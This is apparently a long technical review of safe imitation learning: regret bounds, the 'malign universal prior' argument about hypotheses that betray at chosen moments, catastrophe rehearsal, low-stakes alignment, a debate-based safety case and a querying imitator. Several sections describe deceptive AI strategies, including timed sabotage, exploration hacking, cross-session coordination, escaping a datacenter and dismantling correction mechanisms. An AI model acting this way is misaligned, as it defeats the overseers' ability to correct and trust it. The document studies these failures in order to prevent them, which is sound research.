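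Behavior cloning uses the first order, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains, and measures the divergence in the expert's situations. A developer can change the order or the situations independently. DAgger moves the comparison to the learner's situations, where Sriraman and colleagues tried both orders. A developer can estimate an average over the operator's actions from recordings of her, but an average over the learner's actions also requires knowing how likely she would have been to take them, in situations that the recordings may not contain.

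### After the valve opens

If the mixture with one rival opens the wrong valve at step T and destroys the plant, its total error still never exceeds the guaranteed bound of 4.6 nats. Correctly predicting how the operator would have run the plant cannot undo the damage.

Most regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They replace the sum of losses with a product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened yet. If one of a million factors is 0.01 and the rest are 1, their average is still above 0.999999, but their product is 0.01, which is the actual chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million steps.

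Adding up the risks gives a useful guarantee only if the total is far below 1. A regret of √T is excellent by ordinary standards, but over a million steps it allows a total risk of 1,000, and a catastrophe can be certain once the total reaches 1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run increases. A fixed bound of ln(1/w) doesn't meet that requirement.

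## 2016–2025: errors placed on purpose, and settings where placement does not matter

In the examples so far, a rival hypothesis failed at the worst moment by coincidence, because it left out an exception or because a dangerous moment had a short description. In 2016 Christiano argued that some hypotheses could fail at a moment chosen on purpose. Solomonoff's prior includes programs that simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Christiano suggested that such beings might predict our observations accurately for years, so that their program keeps its weight in the mixture, and then make a false prediction when it benefits them most.

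### Why a hypothesis might choose its moment

Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program that simulates a vast universe receives little penalty if that universe's laws are simple. Christiano guessed that machines with only two to four internal states could produce physics rich enough for life. The program also needs a rule for reading its output from some place in that universe. Beings who understood their own physics could work out which places the simplest rules would read from, and write whatever they liked there.

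They might want to because someone elsewhere may be using the prior to make decisions, which they could influence by controlling its predictions. They wouldn't all have to care about this. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, an exchange with Michael Cohen, who led the 2022 paper on imitation, Christiano notes that a civilization that tries it with a probability of 1% loses only about 7 bits. The beings would begin by reproducing the data that the decision-maker sees, which keeps their weight high. Later they would distort a prediction and lose some of that weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a widely read restatement, emphasizes the claims that many programs contain agents with preferences, that those agents will try to influence the prior, and that they will succeed.

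The honest hypothesis needs many bits to specify one camera, or one plant operator, in an enormous universe. The beings can aim at important decisions in general, so their program doesn't have to list each one. Christiano thought their share of the prior might exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which he called absurdly high.

Suppose the beings start with a weight of 2^-30 (about one in a billion) and the operator's true policy starts with 2^-100. After a long run in which both have predicted her perfectly and everything else has dropped out, the beings have 2^70 times the truth's weight. They can spread this advantage over many errors. If they give the wrong action a probability of one half at some step and she does the right thing, their weight relative to the truth only halves, so they can do this 70 times before the two weights are equal. The mixture would make about 35 wrong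 guesses, all at moments the beings chose, and its error over those steps would be about 48 nats, well below the guaranteed limit of 69.3.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* omits most of this machinery. A predictor might conclude that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, has looked normal so far, and will depart from reality only after some pivotal decision. A clean record is no evidence against that idea, just as it was no evidence against the rival in the two-hypothesis example.

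### Whether such hypotheses outweigh the truth

Cohen objects that the beings couldn't know how to send their message. The rule that writes the program's output is separate from the laws of the universe the program simulates, and nothing inside that universe reveals it. In his example, the output rule has 80 entries with three options each, so the beings face 3^80 equally likely rules. However intelligent they are, guessing the right one carries a penalty of about 127 bits. Christiano answers that the honest hypothesis needs an output rule too, and that a rule that reads one particular camera is extremely complicated. He adds that the beings can ignore rules that produce garbage and write to many simple places at once. This is a good answer because only the relative weights of the hypotheses matter, but it depends on a guess about which rules are simple.

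Cohen also doubts that the beings would go through with the betrayal. They could infer only that their universe has matched somebody's data so far, and a false prediction would end the simulation, which depends on the match.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different doubt in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so beings inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. They can only study practical approximations. A practical predictor would give little weight to programs like theirs, because running them would mean simulating billions of irrelevant galaxies. The beings therefore have influence only over the ideal prior, which they can't reason about well enough to steer. One commenter replies that people often manipulate processes they couldn't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising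 a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter concedes that a predictor already making the best possible use of its computing time couldn't be manipulated this way, since no hypothesis could predict better with the same computing time.

There is a partial answer to whether a treacherous hypothesis can be simpler than the true one. A program that stores the operator's policy and adds a betrayal is longer than the policy alone. If the addition takes ten bits, the treacherous hypothesis has about a thousandth of the true one's weight. (A mixture acting in her place would still follow it at the critical step about once in 1,000 times, ten times the risk the plant's owner will accept.) For the treacherous hypothesis to outweigh the true one, the beings in the simulated universe have to work out her policy from something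 shorter than its description. But then another program could run the same universe and output what the beings actually expect her to do, which would predict her equally well without betraying anyone. The treacherous program can therefore be shorter than the best honest one by at most the number of bits needed to locate that expectation in the simulation.

Christiano and Cohen disagree about roughly this quantity. Cohen thinks a program could make the beings' inference directly, by picking out data that matters to decision-makers, without simulating anyone who might lie. Christiano thinks that describing a prior within itself usually takes far more bits than describing a universe where life evolves and makes the inference. Cohen replies that the beings face the same overhead. Nobody can compute these lengths, so both rely on intuitions about what is simple.

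Cole Wyeth, previously a skeptic, takes the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. It makes data from a robot's camera no more likely in advance than data from the inside of a star, so a hypothesis must normally specify that an intelligent agent is observing. Hypotheses about beings who target decision-makers already imply most of that information. But Wyeth lists many conditions the beings' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis must also specify when they intervene. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't being deceived,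 though that could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Two commenters on Wyeth's post argue about whether a bound on total error is enough to rule out deliberately timed errors. One cites the bound for a computable version of the predictor that limits the length and running time of its programs. The other replies that a hypothesis with goals can stay well below the bound and wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction, and offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound would rule this out. The second commenter is right, because the bound limits the total error but not its timing.

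### Rehearsing the catastrophe

Another response is to look for the errors before they can do harm. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. A learner acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of observations and actions. During training, an oracle can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. The oracle might be a human reviewer or, for a more capable learner, a team of humans and AI systems. There is no time to consult it during a real episode. Christiano scores a learner by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it earns if none occurs.

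With unlimited access to the oracle, a developer can "harden" any competent online learner. Before each real episode, the developer runs the learner in every possible environment. If a run produces a catastrophic transcript, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The process ends because the learner's mistake bound limits how many such transcripts it can produce before it has learned a policy without catastrophes. The catastrophic mistakes therefore all happen in trial runs. These runs also expose a treacherous hypothesis that causes a catastrophe only when the pressure passes 100 bar, since some of them include that pressure.

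The search is hopeless in practice, since a learner that receives one of two readings at each of 100 steps could see any of 2^100 sequences. Christiano considers replacing the search with an adversary, a second system trained to invent situations in which the learner fails. The two play some number of games before each real episode, and the episode begins only if the learner fails in none of them. A learner that fails in one game in a million gets through 1,000 games without failing 99.9% of the time, so the adversary has to be good at finding rare failures. Christiano writes that the method has serious problems and can't work on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also finds adversarial training deficient, and aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior on a given distribution of inputs. It considers cases where a catastrophe detector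 is practical to run during training but not on every later output.

Christiano's scheme also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. A commenter calls this assumption strong, because an earthquake can wreck the plant no matter which policy controls it. The assumption is reasonable only if the oracle judges decisions and not just outcomes. Christiano's definition mostly meets this condition, since it counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations.

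### When no small number of decisions matters much

In 2021 Christiano proposed setting catastrophes aside and first solving alignment for low-stakes settings, where any small number of decisions matters very little. The learner keeps training on new data while it works, so when conditions change it may do badly for a while, but it adapts before much damage accumulates.

His formal argument compares the learner with an aligned system, which plays the role of the benign operator. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the learner chooses y at step t and the aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that one choice can change this quantity. As in Ross and colleagues' proof for imitation, the learner takes over one decision at a time. If $V_t$ is the expected utility when it makes the first t decisions and the aligned system makes the rest, then

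$$V_0-V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t-1}-V_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the learner's choice and $y_t^*$ is the aligned system's. The left side is everything lost by using the learner. On the right, a step costs nothing if the two choices agree and at most ρ if they don't. If the learner deviates M times, the total loss is at most ρM, whenever the deviations occur.

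The right side is also the learner's regret, measured against the aligned system. If the developer could compute $U_t$ exactly and the losses were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a fixed aligned system to compare against, gradient descent would keep the regret to a constant times ρ√T. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its loss.)

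Noticing a mistake and retraining takes time. Let k be this delay, so that data from step t can first influence the decision at step t + k. We can account for the delay by imagining k learners that take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next decision. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is of order ρ√(kT). Christiano sets a looser target of ρk√T, where ρk is the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it. This target is useful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

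If a learner makes at most 100 errors and each costs at most $1,000, its total loss is at most $100,000. This limit holds even if a treacherous hypothesis causes the errors at the 100 most expensive moments, because it already assumes that every error costs $1,000. If noticing an error and retraining takes 50 decisions, the learner may repeat each error 50 times, which raises the limit to $5 million. If one possible error would destroy a plant worth $1 billion, then ρ is $1 billion, and the limit is $100 billion even without any delay. A learner could then make 99 harmless errors and destroy the only plant, and its loss would still be far below the limit.

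The bound on ρ must also hold in states that the learner's own errors have created. Suppose three wrong valves together burst a pipe, but the operator could easily recover from two. After the learner has made two errors, the whole plant depends on the third decision, so ρ is again $1 billion. A setting is low-stakes only if errors can't build up like this faster than someone corrects them. Christiano's condition that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people covers the most serious form of this buildup.

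No one has proved the √T bound for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Christiano argues that this matters less than it seems, because failing to find the best model hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, and the fair comparison is with the best aligned model that training can find. In an online discussion, he added that all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent achieving an online regret bound in practice. If a model does badly on unfamiliar data, developers can retrain on that data and repeat. In the same comment, he said the harder problem was cases where even a few errors are unacceptable. The data distribution might change, and the model might fail by deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. Rather than rely on the regret bound for those cases, he hoped that it wouldn't be much harder for a model to do its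 task while staying well away from anything irreversible, and that developers could train for both. A critic in the discussion doubted that avoiding irreversible actions can be a separate goal when the task itself is large. Splitting the task into many small decisions helps against independent errors, but an AI system's errors are more likely to be correlated.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous because, as Christiano points out, a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand. Retraining corrects only the errors that the feedback identifies, and his derivation assumes perfect feedback.

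### Debate as the source of feedback

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to supply that feedback for systems whose work people can't easily check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debate. One model breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge settles disputes over the smallest claims. If debate works as intended, honest answers earn the most reward.

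The safety case consists of four claims. First, training has brought both players close to their best strategies. Second, players this close to their best strategies are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Third, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, after deployment. Fourth, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate. To support the third claim, the developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes after deployment, and they retrain the agent every k steps.

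Because debate is imperfect feedback, the bound gains a term. Buhl and colleagues give the regret as of order

$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T$$

The first term, which is Christiano's, becomes negligible per decision as T grows, but the second does not. With ρ at $1,000 and ε′ at 1 in 1,000, the second term adds $1 million for every million decisions. More training on the same feedback won't remove it, so the setting has to be able to tolerate a steady rate of errors.

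To make this plausible, the developers run the agent in an offline datacenter for sessions of perhaps 12 hours, in each of which it does work that would take people one or two weeks. The agent then hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. They use the paper only if it passes a series of debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that the errors that debate misses are as harmful as a malicious agent could make them, but argue that sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions, Z. The agent's error rate should be low enough that it takes fewer than Z bad actions in any one session.

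This step depends heavily on how errors are distributed. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 30. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a session is about 1 in 5 million. If 1% is only an average over many sessions, up to a third of the sessions could contain 30 errors while the rest contain none, and a treacherous agent would distribute its errors this way. The safety case therefore requires the error rate to hold within each session. Retraining during the session is meant to ensure this, but it can respond only to errors that debate catches. Buhl and colleagues also warn that the calculation fails if the agent can coordinate across sessions, either by interfering with the reset or because copies of the same system reason alike.

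The treacherous agent is also a problem during training. It might avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. If it succeeds, the debates settle into a pattern that only looks like good play, and the limit on errors no longer applies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out, and that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

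In a high-stakes setting, two of the four claims fail. A low error rate no longer prevents disaster, and developers can't wait for an error and then train on it. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to judge many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. Errors would then occur before they could do harm, as in Christiano's rehearsals. Buhl and colleagues expect this to help keep the error rate down, but not to make the remaining errors tolerable.

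*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. In industries with a long history of safety engineering, a safety case guides the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at deployment. The debate sketch does better in one respect, because it designs the working conditions around the expected errors. But the claim that those conditions are low-stakes needs the kind of hazard analysis the critics have in mind, and the sketch covers only one of the three threats it identifies, research sabotage, in detail. It leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacenter to similar arguments that have not yet been written.

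## 2019–2022: imitators that ask when their hypotheses disagree

When one wrong action can destroy the plant, retraining after the error is too late, so the learner has to detect beforehand that it might err. In the two-hypothesis example, the true policy and the other hypothesis first disagree at step T. The mixture could have detected that disagreement and left the decision to the operator, as a KWIK learner does when it abstains. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers worked out how to do this for learners that act in environments that never restart.

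### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that pursues reward in a world with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward it can earn. Suppose one of two buttons keeps a plant running and the other shuts it down for good, and the learner doesn't know which is which. However it chooses, it will do badly in at least one of the two possible cases. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret guarantees for general environments typically explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

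Kosoy's learner can pass any decision to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Each hypothesis describes both the plant and the advisor. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action, and it delegates to the advisor if any of them doesn't.

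For a planning horizon of H steps, the regret is at most of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the bounds for a horizon of a million steps are about 31,600 for regret and 32 for delegations. But the constants are large enough that, with N hypotheses, the regret bound is informative only for horizons beyond roughly N^6 steps, or 10^18 steps for 1,000 hypotheses. The proof also requires a finite list of hypotheses and a plant with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

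Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, removed these restrictions. Their agent also pursues reward, and its hypotheses describe the environment. It selects hypotheses in order of decreasing weight until they cover a chosen fraction β of the total, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those hypotheses. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

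For any event that hasn't happened yet, there is a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterward. No observation before the event can count against this hypothesis. Treacherous hypotheses are hard to eliminate for the same reason, but here the hypothesis protects the plant. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering this hypothesis, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor, and nobody has to define the event for it.

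The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the protective hypothesis's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and the event takes ten extra bits to describe, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be within about one ten-millionth of 1. The protective hypothesis must also be on the list, which Cohen and Hutter ensure for events that are not too hard to compute.

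It follows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. But the agent is not an imitator: if the mentor flips a fair coin and heads earns twice the reward of tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of deferring approaches zero, but the theorems don't bound how long this takes. An imitator doesn't need to learn how the plant works, and Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda obtained finite bounds for imitation.

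### The imitator

The learner that Cohen and colleagues propose starts with the same hypotheses and prior weights as a Bayesian mixture. At every step, it ranks the hypotheses by current weight and forms a top set, controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. If $w_n$ is the weight of the hypothesis in n-th place, that hypothesis is in the top set when

$$w_n\;\ge\;\alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)$$

For each action a, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to it. These minima usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator spends the remainder on queries:

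$$i(a)=\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}}\nu(a\mid h),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a i(a)$$

It takes each action a itself with probability i(a), and with probability θ it lets the operator act.

The example with three hypotheses about how often the operator vents is small enough to do by hand. Suppose she has vented once and α is 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Weight divided by running total | Chance of venting | Chance of waiting |
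|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.543 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.391 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relaxed | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three figures in the third column are above 0.05, so all three hypotheses are in the top set. The imitator vents with probability 0.1, waits with probability 0.1 and calls the operator with probability 0.8. If the operator is cautious, the overall chance of a vent is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 if she were acting alone and 0.63 for a mixture.

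Raising α to 0.1 would exclude the relaxed hypothesis. The minima would then be 0.5 and 0.1, and the imitator would call the operator only 40% of the time. That would be fine if she were cautious, but if she were relaxed and vented one time in ten, the overall chance of a vent would be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54. A larger α reduces queries but makes the imitator more likely to exclude the true hypothesis.

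The imitator updates its weights only when the operator acts, so it never treats its own actions as evidence about her.

### A treacherous hypothesis at step T

In the two-hypothesis example, the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 and the rival 0.99, so both are in the top set when α is 0.001. Until step T, both predict that the operator will wait, and the imitator waits without asking. At step T the rival predicts a vent, so the minimum probability across the two hypotheses is zero for each action, and the imitator is certain to call the operator. She waits, and the rival's weight falls to zero.

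The imitator therefore behaves exactly as the operator would at every step, with one query. This holds whether T is 1 or 1,000,000, and even if something chose T to do the most damage, because the disagreement that makes the step dangerous also triggers the query. It also holds however heavily the rival outweighs the truth, as long as the truth stays in the top set. One of the paper's authors makes this point in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post that presents the result as a limit on what goal-directed hypotheses inside a learner could accomplish.

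While the true hypothesis is in the top set, i(a) can't exceed the true probability of a. If the operator would never open a valve, the imitator won't open it on its own, whatever probability the other hypotheses assign to opening it. The imitator can take an action only if every hypothesis in the top set gives it a nonzero probability. The 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* used the same property to restrain an optimizer.

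A treacherous hypothesis can still slightly shift how often the imitator takes actions that the operator chooses at random. Suppose she vents half the time, but the probability is 0.4 under a rival hypothesis with 99 times the weight of the true one. The lower of the two probabilities is 0.4 for venting and 0.5 for waiting, so the imitator queries her with the remaining probability of 0.1. The total probability of venting is then 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, five percentage points below her rate. In a comment under the forum post, the author describes shifts like this as the best a treacherous hypothesis can do when any real betrayal would trigger a query.

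Such shifts also provide evidence against the rival, but only about 0.02 nats per query on average. If α is 1 in 10,000, the rival leaves the top set after about 680 queries, or about 6,800 steps. A rival that puts the chance at 0.49 causes a tenth as many queries per step, and each one provides a hundredth as much evidence, so it lasts about a thousand times as long.

### How long the truth stays in the top set

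All of this depends on the true policy being in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with w as its prior weight,

$$P(\text{the truth is in the top set at every step})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The proof reuses the argument about how far bad luck can reduce the truth's weight. The imitator's own actions don't change that weight, so the probability that its reciprocal ever climbs from 1/w to 1/α is again at most α/w. As long as the reciprocal stays below 1/α, the truth's weight is above α, which is enough for inclusion in the top set because the running total in that set's definition never exceeds 1.

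Because the true hypothesis assigns the correct probabilities throughout, a treacherous hypothesis can't displace it by predicting well. Only an unlucky run of the operator's choices can lower the true hypothesis's weight enough to exclude it.

If α = w/10,000, the chance that the truth leaves the top set during a run of any length is at most 1 in 10,000. The plant's owner had asked for at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of deviation at each step. If the operator would not open the wrong valve in any situation, the imitator has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever opening it.

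### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always queried would match the operator perfectly and be useless. The theorem on queries limits the expected sum of their cubed probabilities. Writing |A| for the number of possible actions and s for the limit,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The proof starts with a learner that sees every action the operator takes and predicts with a mixture of only the n hypotheses with the most weight. With n = 1, this is a MAP learner. For any n, the learner's expected total squared error is at most 6/w + 3, so the bound grows with 1/w, as it does for MAP learners, and not with ln(1/w).

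The mixture of the top ten hypotheses and the mixture of the top nine both approach the truth, and they differ only by the tenth hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a share of at least α in the larger mixture, it must approach the truth too, although its squared error can be larger by a factor of order 1/α². The top set contains at most 1/α hypotheses, so the sum of their squared errors can be larger by a factor of order 1/α³.

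However, the imitator sees an action, and so collects evidence about disagreement, only when it queries, which happens with probability θ. Disagreement in the top set produces an error of order θ², and multiplying the two gives θ³. This is why the rival that was off by a tenth as much lasted a thousand times as long.

The imitator can keep querying forever even if the sum of its cubed query probabilities is finite. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would query about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop. If the cubes sum to at most s, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. This bound is a shrinking fraction of the steps as t grows, but it is below t only when t is greater than s.

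In the three-hypothesis example, with w = 0.2 for the cautious hypothesis and α = 0.002, s is 33 billion. The theorem therefore permits a query at every step until step s, even though the problem fits in a four-row table.

### How close the imitator stays to the operator

Let G stand for the condition that the truth is in the top set at every step. The imitator's own probabilities are then never above the true ones, and the shortfalls across all actions add up to exactly θ. In the worked example, they are 0.8 for venting and zero for waiting. The limit on queries therefore also limits the distance between the two policies. With μ(a) for the true probability of action a, Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is less than w,

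$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_a|i_t(a)-\mu_t(a)|\Big)^3\,\Big|\,G\right]\;\le\;\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}$$

So the imitator's own behavior converges to the operator's, without restarts and without a separate training phase.

Convergence alone isn't enough for safety, because earlier errors may already have changed what happens at the plant. The remaining two theorems compare whole runs and require a condition called fairness, which means that the plant and the operator respond to past actions in the same way regardless of who took them. The plant's valves easily meet this condition, but an operator who has spent months away from the controls may violate it by handling a sudden call differently than she would have handled the same situation after a normal shift.

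When the truth is in the top set, the overall probability of an action, including the cases where the operator takes it, satisfies

$$i(a)+\theta\,\mu(a)\;\le\;(1+\theta)\,\mu(a)$$

So the KL divergence at a step, with the imitator's distribution first, is at most ln(1 + θ), which is less than θ. The total is then at most about the expected number of queries. More precisely, over t steps,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{operator}\big)\;\le\;\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right)$$

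with both distributions conditional on G. Ordinary mixtures may have no finite bound in this order. In exchange, the total can keep growing with the length of the run, although the average per step approaches zero.

The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so at every step the imitator at most doubles the operator's chance of taking a given action. Suppose opening one valve would destroy the plant, and the operator would open it with a probability of at most one in a billion at any step, whatever state the plant was in. Over a million steps, her risk of destroying the plant is at most about 0.1%. The imitator's risk is at most about 0.2%, plus α/w for the chance that the truth leaves the top set. This bound requires the one-in-a-billion limit to hold even in situations that the imitator's own actions create.

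### Disasters that take many steps

Doubling becomes a problem when a disaster takes a series of unlikely actions. Suppose waiting at ten rises in a row would burst a pipe. The cautious operator does this with a probability of one in ten billion. The imitator takes over with the original weights and an α of 10^-10, low enough to keep all three hypotheses in the top set throughout. It waits at each rise with an overall probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the chance of ten waits is 0.18^10, or 1 in 28 million, which is 357 times the operator's risk. For the mixture that learned from its own actions, the chance was 10.5%.

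The last theorem covers arbitrary events. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps when the operator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that the event occurs with the imitator in charge while the truth stays in the top set. Then

$$q\;\le\;\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

The limit approaches zero as p does, but only at about the speed of 1/(ln(1/p))³.

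The proof multiplies the factors 1 + θ over the whole run. If the query probabilities in a run sum to S, the imitator is at most e^S times as likely as the operator to produce that run. The difficulty is that the theorem on queries limits only an average over all runs, while the runs that contain the disaster might be the ones with the most querying. If those runs have a total probability of q, their expected sum of cubed query probabilities could be as high as s/q. Allowing for this gives a simpler inequality, from which the theorem follows:

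$$q\,\exp\left(-\Big(\frac{t^2 s}{q}\Big)^{1/3}\right)\;\le\;p$$

Setting q = 1 shows that the limit is informative only if p is below $\exp(-(t^2 s)^{1/3})$. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't rule out a disaster that has probability 1.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem. An employee of a high-end travel agency handles restaurant requests from three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and good photo opportunities. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the list contains 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the restaurants chosen so far more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a star therefore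 quits after one restaurant without one.

With α = 10^-14, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps in each of 20 runs with different random seeds. It queried the employee 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests on three of every eight steps on average, so the imitator queried the employee on about 4% of requests.

One run shows how careful this α makes the imitator. At step 1,000, the hypothesis with nearly all the posterior weight gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22. A rival with about one four-millionth of that weight gave it 0.11. Because the rival was still in the top set, the imitator used 0.11 and added the difference to its probability of querying.

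The theorems are far weaker than these results. There are 17 possible actions, 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. The reported weights imply that all hypotheses started out equal, so 1/w is 531,441, and the limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is

$$s=17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx2.2\times10^{50}$$

No probability exceeds 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Based on the measured number of queries, the sum's expected value appears to be below about 500.

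The theorem on unlikely events does no better. Since t^(2/3) is 1,024 and the cube root of s is about 6.0 × 10^16, it limits the imitator's risk only for events whose probability with the employee in charge is below

$$\exp(-1{,}024\times6.0\times10^{16})\approx\exp(-6\times10^{19})$$

Written as a decimal, that probability would begin with about 27 quintillion zeros. In this experiment, only impossible events are that unlikely. Every possible step has a probability of at least 1 in 1,296, so any possible run has a probability of at least about 10^-102,000. The theorem therefore covers only what the employee would never do, like sending the client who insists on a star to a restaurant without one. The limit for those events is zero, which already follows from taking the minimum over a set that contains the truth.

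The exception is the theorem on the top set, which shows that the chance of the true hypothesis ever leaving that set is at most 1 in 188 million.

The experiment is evidence that the imitator can need far fewer queries than the theorems allow, but it tests an easy case. Every hypothesis is a set of fixed probabilities, so each answer about a client is evidence for or against every wrong hypothesis about that client. No hypothesis matches the employee for 30,000 steps and then deviates. The safety result is also based on only 60 clients. If each client had a 5% chance of quitting, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 60 quit.

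### What the theorems need

Cohen and colleagues name realizability, the assumption that the true policy is on the imitator's list of hypotheses, as a main weakness. If it isn't on the list, the hypotheses may all agree on a wrong prediction, and the imitator then acts without asking. For example, the operator might wait at high pressure when a certain alarm is on. If every hypothesis leaves out the alarm, they all predict venting when it first sounds, so the imitator vents. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest hypothesis on the list rarely caused the bad event, but they don't prove this.

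A developer also has to choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but can't offer general guidance on estimating w, because the estimate depends on the prior. The estimate is easy to get wrong when the prior is over programs. If the developer sets α to a hundredth of the estimated w, and the operator's shortest program turns out to be ten bits longer than expected, α is about ten times the real w, so the bound α/w is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

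Choosing a cautiously small α greatly raises s, the proven limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities. If α is w/100, s is about 24 million × |A|/w⁴. With two actions and w = 2^-100, that is about 10^128, whereas a mixture with the same prior has a total error of at most 69.3 nats. Cohen and colleagues call this fourth-power dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

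They suggest reducing it by letting the operator act alone for the first N steps and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. How much this helps depends on the hypotheses. If half the weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth, and a hundred such observations could raise it from 2^-100 to nearly 1. If each wrong hypothesis fails at a different step, the truth gains very little weight from each observation, and it gains nothing relative to a treacherous hypothesis whose predictions have not yet differed from its own.

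## 2021–2026: what the queries cost, and whether trained networks qualify

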